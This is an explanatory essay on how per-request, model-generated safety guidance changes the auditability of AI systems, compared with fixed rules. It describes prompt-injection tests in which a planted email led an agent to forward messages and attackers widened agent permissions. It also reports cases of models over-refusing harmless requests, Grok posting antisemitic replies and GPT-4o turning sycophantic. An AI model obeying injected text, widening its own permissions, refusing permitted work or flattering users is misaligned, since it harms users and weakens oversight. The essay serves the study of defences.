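# The auditability costs of replacing fixed AI safety rules with guidance generated for each situation

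## Fixed rules, generated guidance and what an audit needs

Companies that deploy AI models usually give them written instructions on how to behave. A bank's assistant may be told not to lend to people in arrears, and a coding agent may be told not to delete files it did not create. People write these instructions before the system goes live, and they stay the same across conversations until somebody edits them. Since 2025, researchers have published several systems in which a model writes safety instructions for each request as it arrives, and another model or an ordinary program applies them. This approach is attractive because nobody can foresee every situation a fixed rule will have to cover. But it makes the system harder for outsiders to check, whether they are regulators or auditors investigating a complaint. The instructions they would want to inspect do not exist until a customer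 writes in, and a busy system may produce a new set for every message.

A *fixed rule* is a safety instruction that someone writes before the system runs. It applies to every case it covers and changes only through a recorded revision. *Generated guidance* means safety instructions that a model writes for one request or task while the system is running. The model that writes them is the *generator*, and the model that answers the user or acts under them is the *acting model*. One model can do both jobs. In *Dynamic Guardrail Generation (DGG)*, for example, a model lists the likely harms in a prompt, writes itself directives against them and then answers.

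An auditor also needs to know how the guidance is used. *Advisory guidance* is text that the acting model reads and may or may not follow. In *Guardian-as-an-Advisor* (Huang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026), for example, it is a risk label and short explanation placed before the user's query. An *enforced policy* is a set of generated constraints that a program checks before any action goes ahead. Tsai and Bagdasarian (2025) built such a system in *Contextual Agent Security* for an agent that handles files and email. In either case, the generator may also state a reason for what it wrote, called the *rationale*, which may differ from whatever actually produced the guidance.

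### A bank's assistant in two versions

In an invented case, a customer writes to her bank's assistant that she has missed her last two loan payments, has been ill since the spring, and would like a larger overdraft until she is back at work.

Version A of the assistant has the fixed rule "no new credit after two missed payments". The acting model refuses the overdraft, as the rule requires for anyone with the same payment record, whether or not they are ill.

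Version B has no such rule. A generator reads the message and the account record and writes "treat as vulnerable, offer no new credit, refer to a specialist". The acting model then declines the overdraft in gentler terms and offers to put her through to the team that helps customers in difficulty. This is probably the better answer. Both versions refuse the overdraft, so a complaint about the refusal would look the same in either case. An investigator could start with a document the bank approved months earlier if the bank used version A, but for version B she would need the guidance generated moments before the reply, which the bank may not have kept.

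Version B's guidance is advisory. The bank could enforce part of it by having a program block any attempt to open a credit line for this customer. A program could hardly enforce "treat as vulnerable", because following that instruction is largely a matter of tone.

### What an audit needs

*Auditability* is how far someone outside the running system can establish what governed its behaviour, and whether that was acceptable. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) has a similar principle for AI agents, that authorised parties must be able to reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions, both during a run and after it. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, separate auditability from transparency and explainability. They argue that an independent assessor with documentation and access to logs can evaluate a system that is neither transparent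 nor explainable. For example, an auditor can check version A using the rule, the account records and the replies, without knowing what happens inside the bank's model.

Verma and colleagues also describe an audit as a check against *predefined* standards, which is a problem for version B. In version A, the rule both steers the model and serves as the standard for judging its replies. The guidance in version B also steers the model, but no person approved it. An auditor who shows that a reply matches the guidance has therefore established what governed the reply, but not whether the reply was acceptable.

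*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) sets a stricter test. Before anyone judges a claim about an agent, it must specify the policy and its version, the actions and period it covers, the records that would settle it and who writes them, and the rule for deciding. "The assistant offered no new credit after two missed payments in March" can pass once the bank names the version of the rule and the records. "The assistant gave every customer suitable guidance" fails because it names no policy for judging what was suitable. The bank could fix this by writing down what good guidance for a customer in arrears must contain, but it would then be writing a fixed standard again, at a more general level.

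An audit also depends on the *audit log*, the stored record from which someone can reconstruct a past case. Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, allow three outcomes when an auditor checks a log against a policy: the system complied, it violated the policy, or the question is undecidable. They prove that if a policy depends on a field that every relevant log entry lacks, no number of other logged events can make the policy checkable. For version B, the guidance is such a field. A bank that stores the customer's message and the assistant's reply, but not the guidance, cannot later show whether the assistant followed it.

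### Five things an auditor can do with a fixed rule

The most basic check is to read the rule beforehand. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that one reason for publishing the Model Spec, a long document on how its models should behave, is that a public target lets people tell whether a behaviour is a bug or a feature. The bank's rule is seven words long, and a compliance officer could find two problems in it within minutes. It is unclear whether a larger overdraft counts as new credit, and whether the rule applies from the second missed payment or the third. She can get the wording changed before the rule affects any customer. With version B she can read the bank's standing instructions to its generator and some samples from trials, but not the guidance that next week's customers will get.

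A fixed rule also gives testers something to test against. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models against the published behaviour rules of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, using 2,360 prompts. One model wrote prompts to probe each statement in the rules, the model under test answered, and another model judged whether the answer adhered to the statement. Because each statement was scored separately, the results showed where a model did worse. OpenAI's GPT-4.1, for example, averaged 79% but scored lower on the statements about political manipulation and regulated advice. A tester can also send thousands of invented customers to version B, but the generator will write new guidance for each one. A bad reply may then mean that the generator wrote poor guidance or that the acting model ignored good guidance. To tell these apart, the tester has to score the guidance separately, against an independent standard.

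Fixed rules also let outsiders compare versions. When OpenAI revised the Model Spec in October 2026, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz had already reviewed an earlier edition in depth, so he worked from a document showing what had changed. Within five days he published *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), which concluded that the old and new versions were much alike in philosophy and in practice. He needed no access to OpenAI's systems to do this. Version B has no successive editions of its guidance to compare. If Monday's guidance differs from Tuesday's, the cause may be different customers, a change the bank made to the generator, or random variation in wording. An auditor can still compare versions of the generator and its standing instructions, and can count how often certain phrases appear in the guidance before and after a change, but this is slower and requires the bank's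 logs.

When something goes wrong under fixed rules, the auditor can name the rule the output broke, as they could if version A had granted the overdraft. In version B, the auditor can make the same kind of finding if the acting model departed from its guidance and the log contains that guidance. But suppose the generator did not account for the illness and wrote only "standard arrears reply, no new credit", and the acting model followed this exactly. The customer would have a fair complaint even though the reply complied with the guidance. The fault would be in the guidance itself, and the auditor could not cite a rule against it unless the bank had written one for the generator.

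Finally, an auditor can *replay* the case, which means running the system again on the recorded inputs to see whether it produces the same guidance or output. With a fixed text, the auditor can also change one line at a time. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, did this in July 2025 after its chatbot Grok posted antisemitic replies on the social network X. According to the company's own account, reproduced in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), a code update had brought obsolete instructions back into use for 16 hours. xAI says it ran experiments on the instructions to isolate the wording at fault. It published the lines it held responsible, including one that told Grok to reply "just like a human" and keep the post engaging. These lines concerned style more than safety, but the method would work equally well on the bank's rule.

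Replay in version B has an extra source of variation, because the generator may write different guidance for the same message. The acting model would then answer under instructions that weren't used in the real customer's case. To avoid this, the investigator needs the original guidance from the log, which she can give directly to the acting model without running the generator. She also needs that text to test how deleting "treat as vulnerable" affects the reply, much as xAI did with its lines.

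Fixed rules are still not easy to audit. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) tested twelve leading models on scenarios in which two legitimate principles conflicted. The published rules tended to be flawed where the models' answers diverged most, and the study found both direct contradictions and ambiguous passages. An auditor may therefore find that an output broke one rule by obeying another. However, the researchers could find these faults because the rules were public and stayed the same long enough to examine, whereas nobody can test guidance that has not yet been generated.

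### Generated text compared with trained judgment

How much auditability the bank loses under version B depends on what it had before. It might never have had a rule, and many systems rely instead on judgment that training has put into a model's weights, the numbers from which the model computes its output. The bank could give such a model its customer's message with no instruction about arrears and trust it to be careful with money and kind to the sick. Developers increasingly favour this approach. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026), in *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, generally prefer judgment to strict rules, while granting that it is less predictable and harder to evaluate. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* likewise calls for good judgment in situations that a model's instructions do not address.

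Trained judgment is the hardest of the three for an auditor to work with, because there is no text between the message and the reply to examine. OpenAI faced this difficulty in April 2025, after an update to GPT-4o made the model flatter users, endorse their doubts and feed their anger. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives a much vaguer explanation than xAI's. OpenAI had no offending line to quote. Its "early assessment" was that several training changes, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, had each looked beneficial alone but may together have tipped the balance towards sycophancy. Two incidents with different causes, each described by the company responsible, are weak evidence for a general rule, but the explanations differ about as one would expect, given what the investigators had to examine.

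In the GPT-4o case, the Model Spec explicitly discouraged sycophancy, so OpenAI could call the behaviour a failure before it understood the cause. A published document can thus be a standard for judging a reply even if it did not govern that reply. Anthropic uses its constitution in training, but warns that Claude's outputs may not always adhere to it. An auditor can check whether a reply agrees with the constitution, but cannot assume that the constitution produced it.

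Version B is easier to audit than trained judgment because every case leaves written guidance that the bank can date, store and search. An auditor could find all the customers who mentioned an illness and list those whose guidance failed to treat them as vulnerable, which would show her where a mistake entered as well as that one occurred. The text only records what the acting model received, though, and if the guidance is advisory, it may have had little effect on the reply. The generator's wording also comes from trained weights, so the bank still depends on a model's judgment, but that judgment now produces a written result before the reply goes out.

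The bank loses something by moving from version A to version B, because it gives up a sentence that it could approve once for all its customers. But it could keep part of that sentence, "no new credit after two missed payments", as a fixed rule and let the generator decide only how to speak to the customer and where to refer her. An auditor could then check the credit decision exactly as she did under version A, and would have extra work only on the tone and the referral.

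## Guidance written for a model to read

In version B of the bank's assistant, the acting model read the guidance as a line of text before it replied. Researchers have built several systems that work this way, and they differ a good deal in what they leave for an auditor. Some produce a note only for messages that look risky. In one, the developers can train the guidelines into the model, so no guidance text remains when a customer writes in.

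### Advice in place of a refusal

Many chat services run a second, smaller model that screens messages for the main one. Researchers call it a *guardian* or guardrail model, and most guardians are classifiers, which sort each message into a category such as "safe" or "privacy risk". Huang and colleagues write the usual arrangement as a formula, in which x is the user's message, g the guardian, f the acting model and y the reply:

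y = f(x) if g(x) = Safe; otherwise y = Reject(g(x))

When the guardian finds a risk, the system sends a stock refusal, and the acting model has no part in the reply. Some newer guardians also write an explanation, but the system only attaches it to the refusal.

This is easy to audit, since the label alone settles what happens to a flagged message. It also blocks many requests that the operator would have been happy to answer. A company may allow its assistant to write romantic fiction as long as it isn't explicit, while a guardian built for maximum caution rejects the whole request. In Guardian-as-an-Advisor, the guardian advises instead:

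(c, e) = g(x)

x′ = [Risk = c; Explanation = e] ∥ x

y = f(x′)

The guardian returns a label and an explanation in ordinary language. The system puts both in front of the user's message, and the acting model answers the combined prompt. The user sees only the reply. The acting model also keeps its operator's standing rules, so an auditor may find two sets of instructions behind one answer, and people will have approved only the standing rules.

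The label is either "harmful" or "harmless", but the explanation can include two further concerns about a harmless message. The model might overstate its knowledge or abilities (honesty), or typing errors or slang might lead it to misinterpret the message (robustness). For a request to display the live weather forecast for Paris, the explanation in the training data states that the model cannot access or verify live data. This describes a problem without specifying what the acting model should do about it, so an auditor has to decide what the advice required before she can check whether the reply followed it. Version B's "offer no new credit" would require less interpretation.

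If the guardian labels a message plainly harmless, the system forwards it unchanged. The bank's customer, who mentions an illness and asks for a larger overdraft, has written nothing dangerous, so a guardian of this kind would probably give the acting model no advice about her. An auditor who found no guidance in the prompt could mistake this for a gap in the records unless they also had the guardian's label.

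An investigator would also need the exact prompt, because the published formula does not quite match the published template. The formula puts the advice before the user's message, but the template in the paper's appendix puts it after the message and introduces it as the guard model's suggestions. Order can affect a model's answer, so if she rebuilt the prompt from the formula, she might be testing a prompt the acting model never received.

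### Accuracy and speed

Huang and colleagues trained their seven-billion-parameter guardian, GuardAdvisor, on GuardSet, a collection of about 208,000 messages from more than 55 public datasets. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, wrote an explanation for each message. GPT-4o-mini then discarded examples whose label and explanation didn't match, and two people each checked a sample of 128, finding one error in total. GuardAdvisor therefore learned what deserves a warning mostly from another model's explanations. GuardSet is public, so an auditor can search it, but it contains no policy that a person signed.

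The researchers compared GuardAdvisor with other guardians on 8,774 test messages:

| Guardian | Harmless messages correct | Harmful messages correct | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (Meta) | 57.1% | 96.1% | 76.6% |
| Llama Guard 4 (Meta) | 64.4% | 94.2% | 79.3% |
| WildGuard | 91.7% | 89.1% | 90.4% |
| Granite Guardian (IBM) | 92.1% | 89.1% | 90.6% |
| GPT-4o, prompted as an advisor | 95.4% | 87.4% | 91.4% |
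| GuardAdvisor | 95.1% | 86.0% | 90.5% |

GuardAdvisor is about as accurate as the better classifiers, although it had the harder task of explaining its label and picking out the honesty and robustness cases. It failed on roughly one harmful message in seven, either because the label was wrong or because the explanation did not fit it. The effect of an error also depends on the system's design. Llama Guard 3 mislabelled 43% of the harmless messages. A system that forces refusals would have refused all of those messages, while in an advisory system the users would still have got an answer, though from a model with a misleading note in its input.

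In the researchers' tests with two small acting models, the advice added just over 2% to the response time when one message in a thousand was harmful, and between 8% and 10% when one in ten was. The researchers also propose a faster version in which the acting model starts its answer while the guardian is still reading, and the system abandons the draft if the guardian flags a problem.

### Whether the acting model has to comply

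Nothing in the basic pipeline makes the acting model obey. Huang and colleagues deal with this in a proof. They define β(e) as an upper limit on the probability that the acting model breaks the safety policy after the guardian has marked a message harmful and supplied the explanation e. If R stands for the expected safety risk of a reply, on a scale from 0 to 1, then

R(advice) ≤ R(forced refusal) + β(e)

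A stock refusal carries no risk by definition, so advising the acting model on a flagged message instead adds a risk of at most β, the chance that the model disregards the advice. The operator can reduce β to zero by forcing the response to begin with the opening words of a refusal, but the system then works as a classifier again and refuses the request for romantic fiction.

Huang and colleagues argue that β will be tiny in practice, because a concrete explanation makes the words of a refusal more probable. This is plausible, but they did not measure it, and their comparison of replies with and without advice covered only harmless messages. They do describe how an operator could measure β, by taking the failure rate among N flagged messages and adding a margin of √(ln(2/δ)/2N), where δ is the accepted chance that the resulting limit is too low. For 1,000 messages and δ = 5%, the margin is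 about 4.3 percentage points, so even a test with no failures would not rule out a failure rate of about one in 23 flagged messages.

### A model that writes its own directives

*Dynamic Guardrail Generation (DGG)* uses the same model to write the directives and the reply, with no separate guardian. Because the directives are imperatives, an auditor can check the reply against them more easily than against a description of a risk. She can also see which harms the model identified. If it missed one, there will be no directive against that harm and no second model to detect the omission.

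The final stage relies only on another instruction in the prompt to keep the model strictly within its directives. In tests with GPT-3.5, the method reduced bias by 41% on one dataset and toxicity by up to 60% on another. On toxicity it did worse than Self-Correct, an older method in which the model revises an answer it has already written. These results show that the mechanism can work, but GPT-3.5 is several generations old, so they are weak evidence of how much a current model would gain from it.

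### Advisors trained on results

A guardian like GuardAdvisor learns from examples of good explanations, whereas *How to Train Your Advisor* (Asawa, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) trains a small advisor model on the results of its advice. The advisor writes advice for each input, a larger model answers with that advice in its prompt, and the answer's score serves as the advisor's reward. The larger model never changes, so the method works even on a commercial model whose weights are secret.

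In the simplest version, the advisor writes its advice first and the larger model then answers. In another, the larger model makes a first attempt, the advisor comments on it, and the larger model revises. For long coding tasks, the advisor adds new advice every five steps. The second version would suit an auditor best because she could compare the larger model's answers before and after the advice.

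The gains are large on some tasks. An advisor trained with a cheap model raised GPT-5.2's accuracy on tax calculations from 67.2% to 85.6%, and another cut the number of steps Gemini 3 Pro needed for coding tasks from 31.7 to 26.3 without lowering its success rate. But bad advice can lower performance, even though the acting model is free to ignore it. Before training, the tax advisor reduced GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy from 64.8% to 52.0%.

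Asawa and colleagues tested skill and personalisation, not safety, but one of their findings bears on the choice between fixed and generated text. They gave each invented user a hidden preference, for example about the length of a review, which the advisor had to discover from rewards alone. The trained advisor, which writes a short note for each case, satisfied these preferences better than a fixed prompt that listed them all correctly. This is a fair argument for generated guidance. But anyone could check the fixed prompt, whereas the advisor's knowledge of the preferences is in its weights, and an auditor would have to infer it from many separate pieces of advice. Early in training, the advisor also made up preferences that the users did not have, and a single note based on one of these might look just like a sound one.

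### Guidelines trained into the model

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Guided Adaptive Safety Alignment*, have a model write one guideline for a whole pattern of attack, such as harmful requests presented as fiction. The model drafts the guideline from a small set of harmful and harmless examples. It then applies the draft to further examples, checks which harmful requests it allowed and which harmless ones it refused, and revises the draft. After four rewrites, the model keeps the version it scores highest of the five. The guideline exists before the next user arrives and the operator can reuse it, so it is not quite generated guidance in the sense of text written for a single request.

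The operator can place the guideline in the prompt, where the acting model reads it but does not have to follow it. The researchers tested this on three sizes of the Qwen3 model against two fixed texts, a short safety reminder and a longer policy based on OpenAI's usage policies. Each score below is the average of two rates: how often the model avoided an unsafe reply to a harmful prompt, and how often it did not refuse a harmless one. WildJailbreak and MaliciousEducator contain prompts that try to trick a model into helping with something harmful, and harmless prompts that resemble them.

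| Model size (parameters) and test | No guidance | Fixed reminder | Fixed policy | Generated guideline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion, WildJailbreak | 70.7% | 82.6% | 86.0% | 77.6% |
| 4 billion, MaliciousEducator | 56.7% | 72.2% | 80.0% | 73.3% |
| 8 billion, WildJailbreak | 72.6% | 90.9% | 89.6% | 96.0% |
| 8 billion, MaliciousEducator | 53.3% | 81.1% | 83.3% | 96.7% |
| 14 billion, WildJailbreak | 74.3% | 90.2% | 92.8% | 94.3% |
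| 14 billion, MaliciousEducator | 48.9% | 77.8% | 87.8% | 94.4% |

The generated guideline scored higher than both fixed texts on the two larger models, but lower than the fixed policy on the smallest. Much of the smallest model's trouble came from how it wrote its guideline. When the researchers gave it the guideline that the 8-billion model had written, its WildJailbreak score rose from 77.6% to 92.8%. A likely reason is that the smallest model had written an instruction to respond as usual if a prompt was "clearly fictional", the disguise that many of the attacks use, while the 8-billion model's guideline required refusal even in a fictional context. A careful reader could have caught that mistake before anyone used the guideline.

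The operator can also train the model to follow the guideline when the text is absent at run time. The model first answers a set of prompts with the guideline included, and a program keeps the answers that correctly refuse or help. The developers then train the model on those answers, paired with the same prompts without the guideline. A further round of training targets the remaining errors. Afterwards, the model behaves roughly as if it had read the guideline.

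On WildJailbreak, the first round of this training raised the 8-billion-parameter model from 72.6% to 86.7%, compared with the 96.0% it reached with the guideline in its prompt. The trained model also refused more harmless requests. In one case it reasoned that a story request was acceptable because the characters consented, but refused it anyway. Attackers who adapted their prompts to the trained models still succeeded in 28% to 65% of cases, depending on the model and the attack. Training a guideline into a model turns the guidance back into trained judgment, so an auditor can use the original text only as a standard for judging replies.

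### Deciding when to look up a rule

*Mitigating the Safety-Utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) keeps the rules fixed and lets the model decide when to consult them. The rules are 107 short entries in 21 categories. If the model judges that a request may be unsafe, it writes a search query, and a tool returns the closest entries, three by default. The model reads them and decides whether they apply. In one example, a user asks how to beat his wife at checkers. A model trained on reasoning about written rules treated this as possible harassment and refused. The model with the lookup tool retrieved the policies, found that they did not apply and gave strategy tips.

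After training, the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 using this approach gave safe answers to 99.0% of harmful prompts and refused 4.3% of harmless ones, compared with 68.9% and 5.1% for the same model with no safety instructions. The approach also gives an auditor a document she can read in advance. But a rule has no direct effect on a case if the model never looks it up, and a poorly chosen search query may return the wrong entries.

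How often the model consults the rules depends on small choices in training. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the 4-billion-parameter model consulted them more and more often. When the researchers added a small penalty for each lookup on harmless but alarming prompts, it stopped consulting the rules on such prompts in fewer than 50 training steps. They settled on a third method that gives extra weight to whichever behaviour is rarer. The final scores were close in all three versions, with safety between 98.7% and 99.1% and wrongful refusals between 4.4% and 6.0%, so someone who saw only the replies would have had little chance of telling which model had checked the rules.

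The model's own account of a lookup cannot replace the tool's record of it. Before the training, the models sometimes invented rules and wrote as though they had retrieved them. To address this, the researchers gave such answers a reward of zero.

### Rules that people supply at run time

Some guardian models are called "dynamic" even though no model writes their rules. Older guardians learned a fixed list of harms in training, while these take a written policy as part of their input, so an operator can change the rules without retraining them. *DynaGuard* (Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Air Canada, which was held legally responsible for refunds its chatbot had mistakenly offered. No standard list of harms includes refunds, but an airline can write a rule about them.

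DynaGuard reads the operator's rules and the conversation, and returns a pass or a fail with an optional explanation. On the researchers' own test, whose policies contain up to 91 rules, the 8-billion-parameter version scored 73.1 out of 100 on F1, a measure lowered by both missed violations and false alarms. GPT-4o-mini scored 70.1 and Llama Guard 3 scored 13.1. The acting model need not see the verdict, and the operator decides whether a failed reply reaches the user. Hoover and colleagues also sent the explanation back to the acting model so that it could correct itself, which raised the accuracy of a small model, Ministral-8B, from 57.3% to 63.8% on an instruction-following test. In that arrangement, a person writes the rule, but the explanation is generated guidance, which the acting model may again disregard.

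Ant Group's *SingGuard* (2026) applies the same idea to images as well as text, and can check the operator's policy rule by rule and name the rule that a message or reply broke. Because content allowed under one policy may be forbidden under another, an auditor has to know which version was in force. This is ordinary version control, and the bank could handle "no new credit after two missed payments" this way. The guardian still makes mistakes when applying the rules. Its accuracy was 74.15% when the researchers changed the policies, compared with 64.65% for Qwen3-VL-8B, a general-purpose model.

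*SingGuard* may also label a risk safe if the policy does not mention it, but an auditor can trace that failure to a gap in text that people wrote. How much else the auditor can trace depends on the model's mode. In slow mode, it writes out its check of the rules before it gives a verdict. In fast mode, it gives the verdict and the rule. A hybrid mode saves time by stopping as soon as the model is confident, and in those cases it outputs only "safe" or "unsafe", without a rule.

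## Generated policies enforced by a program

The acting models in the last section could disregard the guidance they read. When an agent uses tools, an operator can instead have a program enforce a policy that a generator writes for the task. Each of the agent's actions, such as sending an email or moving a file, goes through a tool call, a short structured command that an ordinary program can inspect. Under an enforced policy, the agent can still propose any call, but a call that the program blocks has no effect.

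Phones and computers have long restricted software in a similar way. The developer of an Android app knows what the app is for and can choose the permissions it needs. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, point out that an agent has no such developer, only a request in ordinary language. If a user asks a browser agent to comment on one issue in a software project, the agent needs to open that issue and type in the comment box. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the agent no longer needs the comment box. Someone has to work out the permissions from each request, and requests are often vague. Tsai and Bagdasarian would ideally have a personal security expert do this, but no one could afford one for every request, so they use a model.

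### Conseca's email policy

Tsai and Bagdasarian first described their system, Conseca, in January 2025. Its generator reads the user's request, the documentation for the tools, and *trusted context*, which is information the developer considers safe from tampering. In the prototype, an assistant for a Linux computer, trusted context included email addresses, file names, the user's name and the date. It excluded the text of emails so that instructions a stranger put in an email, an attack known as prompt injection, could not reach the generator.

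For each tool, the generator decides whether the agent may use it at all, writes a constraint on how, and adds a rationale in plain English. In one worked example, a user called Alice asks the agent to get her unread work emails and respond to any that are urgent. Part of the resulting policy is as follows:

| Tool | Allowed | Constraint | Rationale, in summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send email | Yes | Sender contains "alice", recipient contains "@work.com", subject contains "urgent" | The agent must send urgent responses, and only to users on the work email list |
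| Delete email | No | None needed | The task involves no deletion |

The constraints are text patterns, so the program gives the same answer whenever it checks the same call. If it blocks a call, it sends the rationale back to the agent, which can try something else.

If every call went through the program, an auditor with this policy can be sure that the agent deleted no emails during the task, whatever it read in the inbox. She can also find faults in the policy. The rationale limits recipients to people on the work list, but the pattern accepts any address at the company. The agent could not answer an urgent email with the subject line "Server down" without changing the subject line. No constraint covers the body of the message, so the agent could write anything to a colleague under the subject line "urgent".

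Tsai and Bagdasarian rely on experts, possibly automated, to check that each rationale matches its constraint, but that check would not catch every mistake. In a May 2025 talk, Tsai and Bagdasarian showed the policy for another request, to forward emails about urgent vulnerabilities to the engineer on call. It had the same constraints on sending, so the agent could have forwarded the emails to anyone at the company, and the rationale did not mention the engineer either. The generator probably had no access to information about who was on call. An auditor would notice the problem only by comparing the policy with the original request.

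### The 20-task trial

Tsai and Bagdasarian tested the prototype on 20 tasks involving files and email, running each five times with Gemini 1.5 Pro. They compared it with an unrestricted agent and two fixed policies. The permissive policy allowed everything except deletion, and the restrictive one blocked any action that would change something. They also planted an email with a request for the agent to forward messages about urgent security problems.

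| Policy | Average tasks completed, out of 20 | Blocked inappropriate forwarding |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.0 | No |
| Permissive fixed policy | 12.2 | No |
| Restrictive fixed policy | 0.0 | Yes |
| Conseca | 12.0 | Yes |

The unrestricted agent forwarded the messages even when the user had only asked it to categorise her email. With Conseca, the agent could forward them only when the user had asked it to perform the tasks in urgent emails. The agent completed about as many tasks under Conseca's generated policies as under the permissive policy, which did not block the unrequested forwarding.

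This evidence is encouraging but thin. The trial had one planted email, and the researchers wrote the tasks themselves and called the results preliminary. The model is also old. One of the 20 tasks was much like Alice's, and the agent failed it in most runs under all four conditions. Even without a policy, it ran past its limit of 100 actions, so the trial cannot show whether a policy like hers would have let the agent finish the job.

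### Permitted sequences in Sapien

Conseca checks each call separately, which is a problem when the right action depends on information the agent doesn't have yet. Suppose a user asks the agent to refund the person who sent her money last week. The agent must be able to send money, but the recipient and amount are unknown until it reads her transactions, which happens after Conseca's policy is set.

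Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sapien*, address this with policies that take account of what the agent has already done and learned. Tsai and Bagdasarian are the other two authors of the paper, which appeared in October 2026. A Sapien policy defines a set of permitted sequences of tool calls. If h is the sequence of calls so far and a is the next call the agent proposes, the program allows a only when h followed by a is the beginning of at least one permitted sequence. In Sapien's notation, a policy for the refund might look roughly like this:

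`list_transactions@history . send_money(recipient=PREDICATE(sent_last_week), amount=PREDICATE(received_last_week))`

The dot means "and then", and `@history` saves the result of the first call. A *predicate* is a short Python function that returns true or false, and the generator writes it along with the policy. Here the agent must read the transactions first. It may then make one payment, to somebody who sent money last week and for an amount that was received. Other symbols allow the agent to choose between steps, repeat them, or work on two subtasks in any order.

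An auditor could also find a mistake in this version. If two people sent money last week, the agent could send one of them the amount the other had sent. To notice this, the auditor would have to read the Python functions as well as the line above. She would also need the saved transactions to work out which payments the policy permitted on the day. Conseca's policy for Alice would have been easier for a non-programmer to check.

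Ordinary code cannot check some conditions, such as whether an email faithfully summarises a document. A Sapien predicate can refer such a question to a model, which is given only the relevant texts and answers yes or no. A wrong "yes" does limited damage because the other constraints still apply, so the agent could send a bad summary to Alice but not to a stranger. But when a policy uses such a predicate, the auditor cannot tell from the policy alone whether the program should have allowed the call, because the decision also depended on the model's answer.

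Models may play a larger part in enforcement in products that use these ideas. Conseca's prototype enforced policies with simple pattern matching. Gemini CLI, Google's command-line assistant, has a setting named after Conseca that is off by default, and its documentation describes the feature as using a language model to "generate and enforce" policies. If a model does judge each call, reading the policy would no longer be enough to determine what the agent could do.

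### Policies generated in parts

A request such as "do the tasks on my to-do list" doesn't specify which tools the agent will need after it fetches the list. Sapien's generator can therefore write a policy that permits only the fetch and leaves a gap, marked `defer`, for the rest. After the fetch, the system calls the generator again with the text of the list, and the new piece of policy goes into the gap. In the paper's example, the list contains two jobs, forwarding an invoice to the accounts department and emailing Alice a summary of some notes. The new piece permits one email for each job and sets the recipients.

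This is much tighter than allowing every tool from the start. However, no complete policy exists when the task begins, so anyone who approved the policy then would be approving an incomplete one. The generator also now reads outside text, which Conseca was designed to avoid. Tiffany and colleagues argue that the user has delegated the instructions to the list, as if she had pasted it into her request. This is reasonable when only she can edit the list. The researchers acknowledge that if someone else has changed it, the new piece of policy will permit what that person wrote.

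The risk is greater when a model can revise the policy after any tool result. Progent, an earlier system, works this way, and *Trident* (2026) reports tests of it on 45 tasks whose plans depend on outside content. When the testers approved every policy update, attacks succeeded in 7.0% to 41.8% of runs, depending on the model. The rate was still 5.8% to 11.9% under the assumption that a user would reject any update that visibly contained the attacker's request. An auditor who had only the final policy from a successful attack might conclude that the agent had stayed within its permissions, when the attack had widened them.

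*Trident* uses templates, which are rules an administrator writes with a blank to be filled in later. For example, a template might allow one payment of at most $5,000 to a given account, provided the account comes from the company's own vendor records. The model can select this template for a task or lower the limit, but it cannot write a new template or loosen an existing one. When the agent looks up the vendor, the program fills in the account number without consulting a model. The auditor can then read the rule as a person wrote it and, for each case, needs to check only the account number and any lowered limit.

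### Completion rates and time

Tiffany and colleagues tested Sapien with four recent models from Google and Anthropic on two sets of tasks. AgentDojo has 97 short tasks, and Toolathlon has 108 longer ones in which the agent can use more than 600 tools. They compared Sapien with an unrestricted agent and with an agent restricted to a list of permitted tools generated for each task. The list was in the style of Conseca but did not constrain how the agent used a tool, so the results do not show how much Sapien improves on Conseca.

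On AgentDojo, the agent completed one to five fewer tasks with Sapien than with no policy. On the full Toolathlon set, which the researchers ran only with Gemini 3.8 Flash, its success rate came within 4% of the unrestricted agent's. On a sample of 20 Toolathlon tasks with all four models, it succeeded in 43 of 80 runs, compared with 45 without a policy.

Generating the policies took much longer than enforcing them. The program's ordinary checks took less than a millisecond per step, but generating a policy took an average of 148 seconds per task on the full Toolathlon set and 43 to 100 seconds on AgentDojo. Filling a gap during a task took another 74 to 196 seconds. An average Toolathlon task lasted 679 seconds with Sapien and 548 without a policy. On AgentDojo, writing the policy took about two-thirds of the total time. These times exclude human review.

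### Whether a policy permits any harmful sequence

Security testers usually plant malicious text where an agent will read it and count how often the agent obeys. A low count may only mean that the model was good at ignoring the text. Tiffany and colleagues wanted to know what the policy itself would prevent, so they assumed that an attacker already controlled the agent completely. Under that assumption, a policy rules out an attack when no sequence of calls it permits achieves the attacker's goal.

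They also made the pessimistic assumptions that every yes/no question to a model got the answer "yes" and that any gap the generator filled using text an attacker could control permitted every tool. They trusted only the initial policy generation and the filling of gaps from text an attacker could not control.

Three automated checks then settled most cases. An attack failed if the policy forbade a tool it needed. It succeeded if the policy allowed a known successful sequence, which AgentDojo supplies for each attack. It also succeeded if another model, given the policy and the goal, found a permitted sequence that worked. The researchers judged the remaining cases by hand. The table gives the share of attacks that each kind of policy ruled out.

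| Model | AgentDojo, tool list | AgentDojo, Sapien | Toolathlon sample, tool list | Toolathlon sample, Sapien |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 86.4% | 93.4% | 30.0% | 67.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.7% | 93.2% | 35.0% | 77.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 86.8% | 95.2% | 30.0% | 62.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 85.8% | 94.8% | 22.5% | 85.0% |

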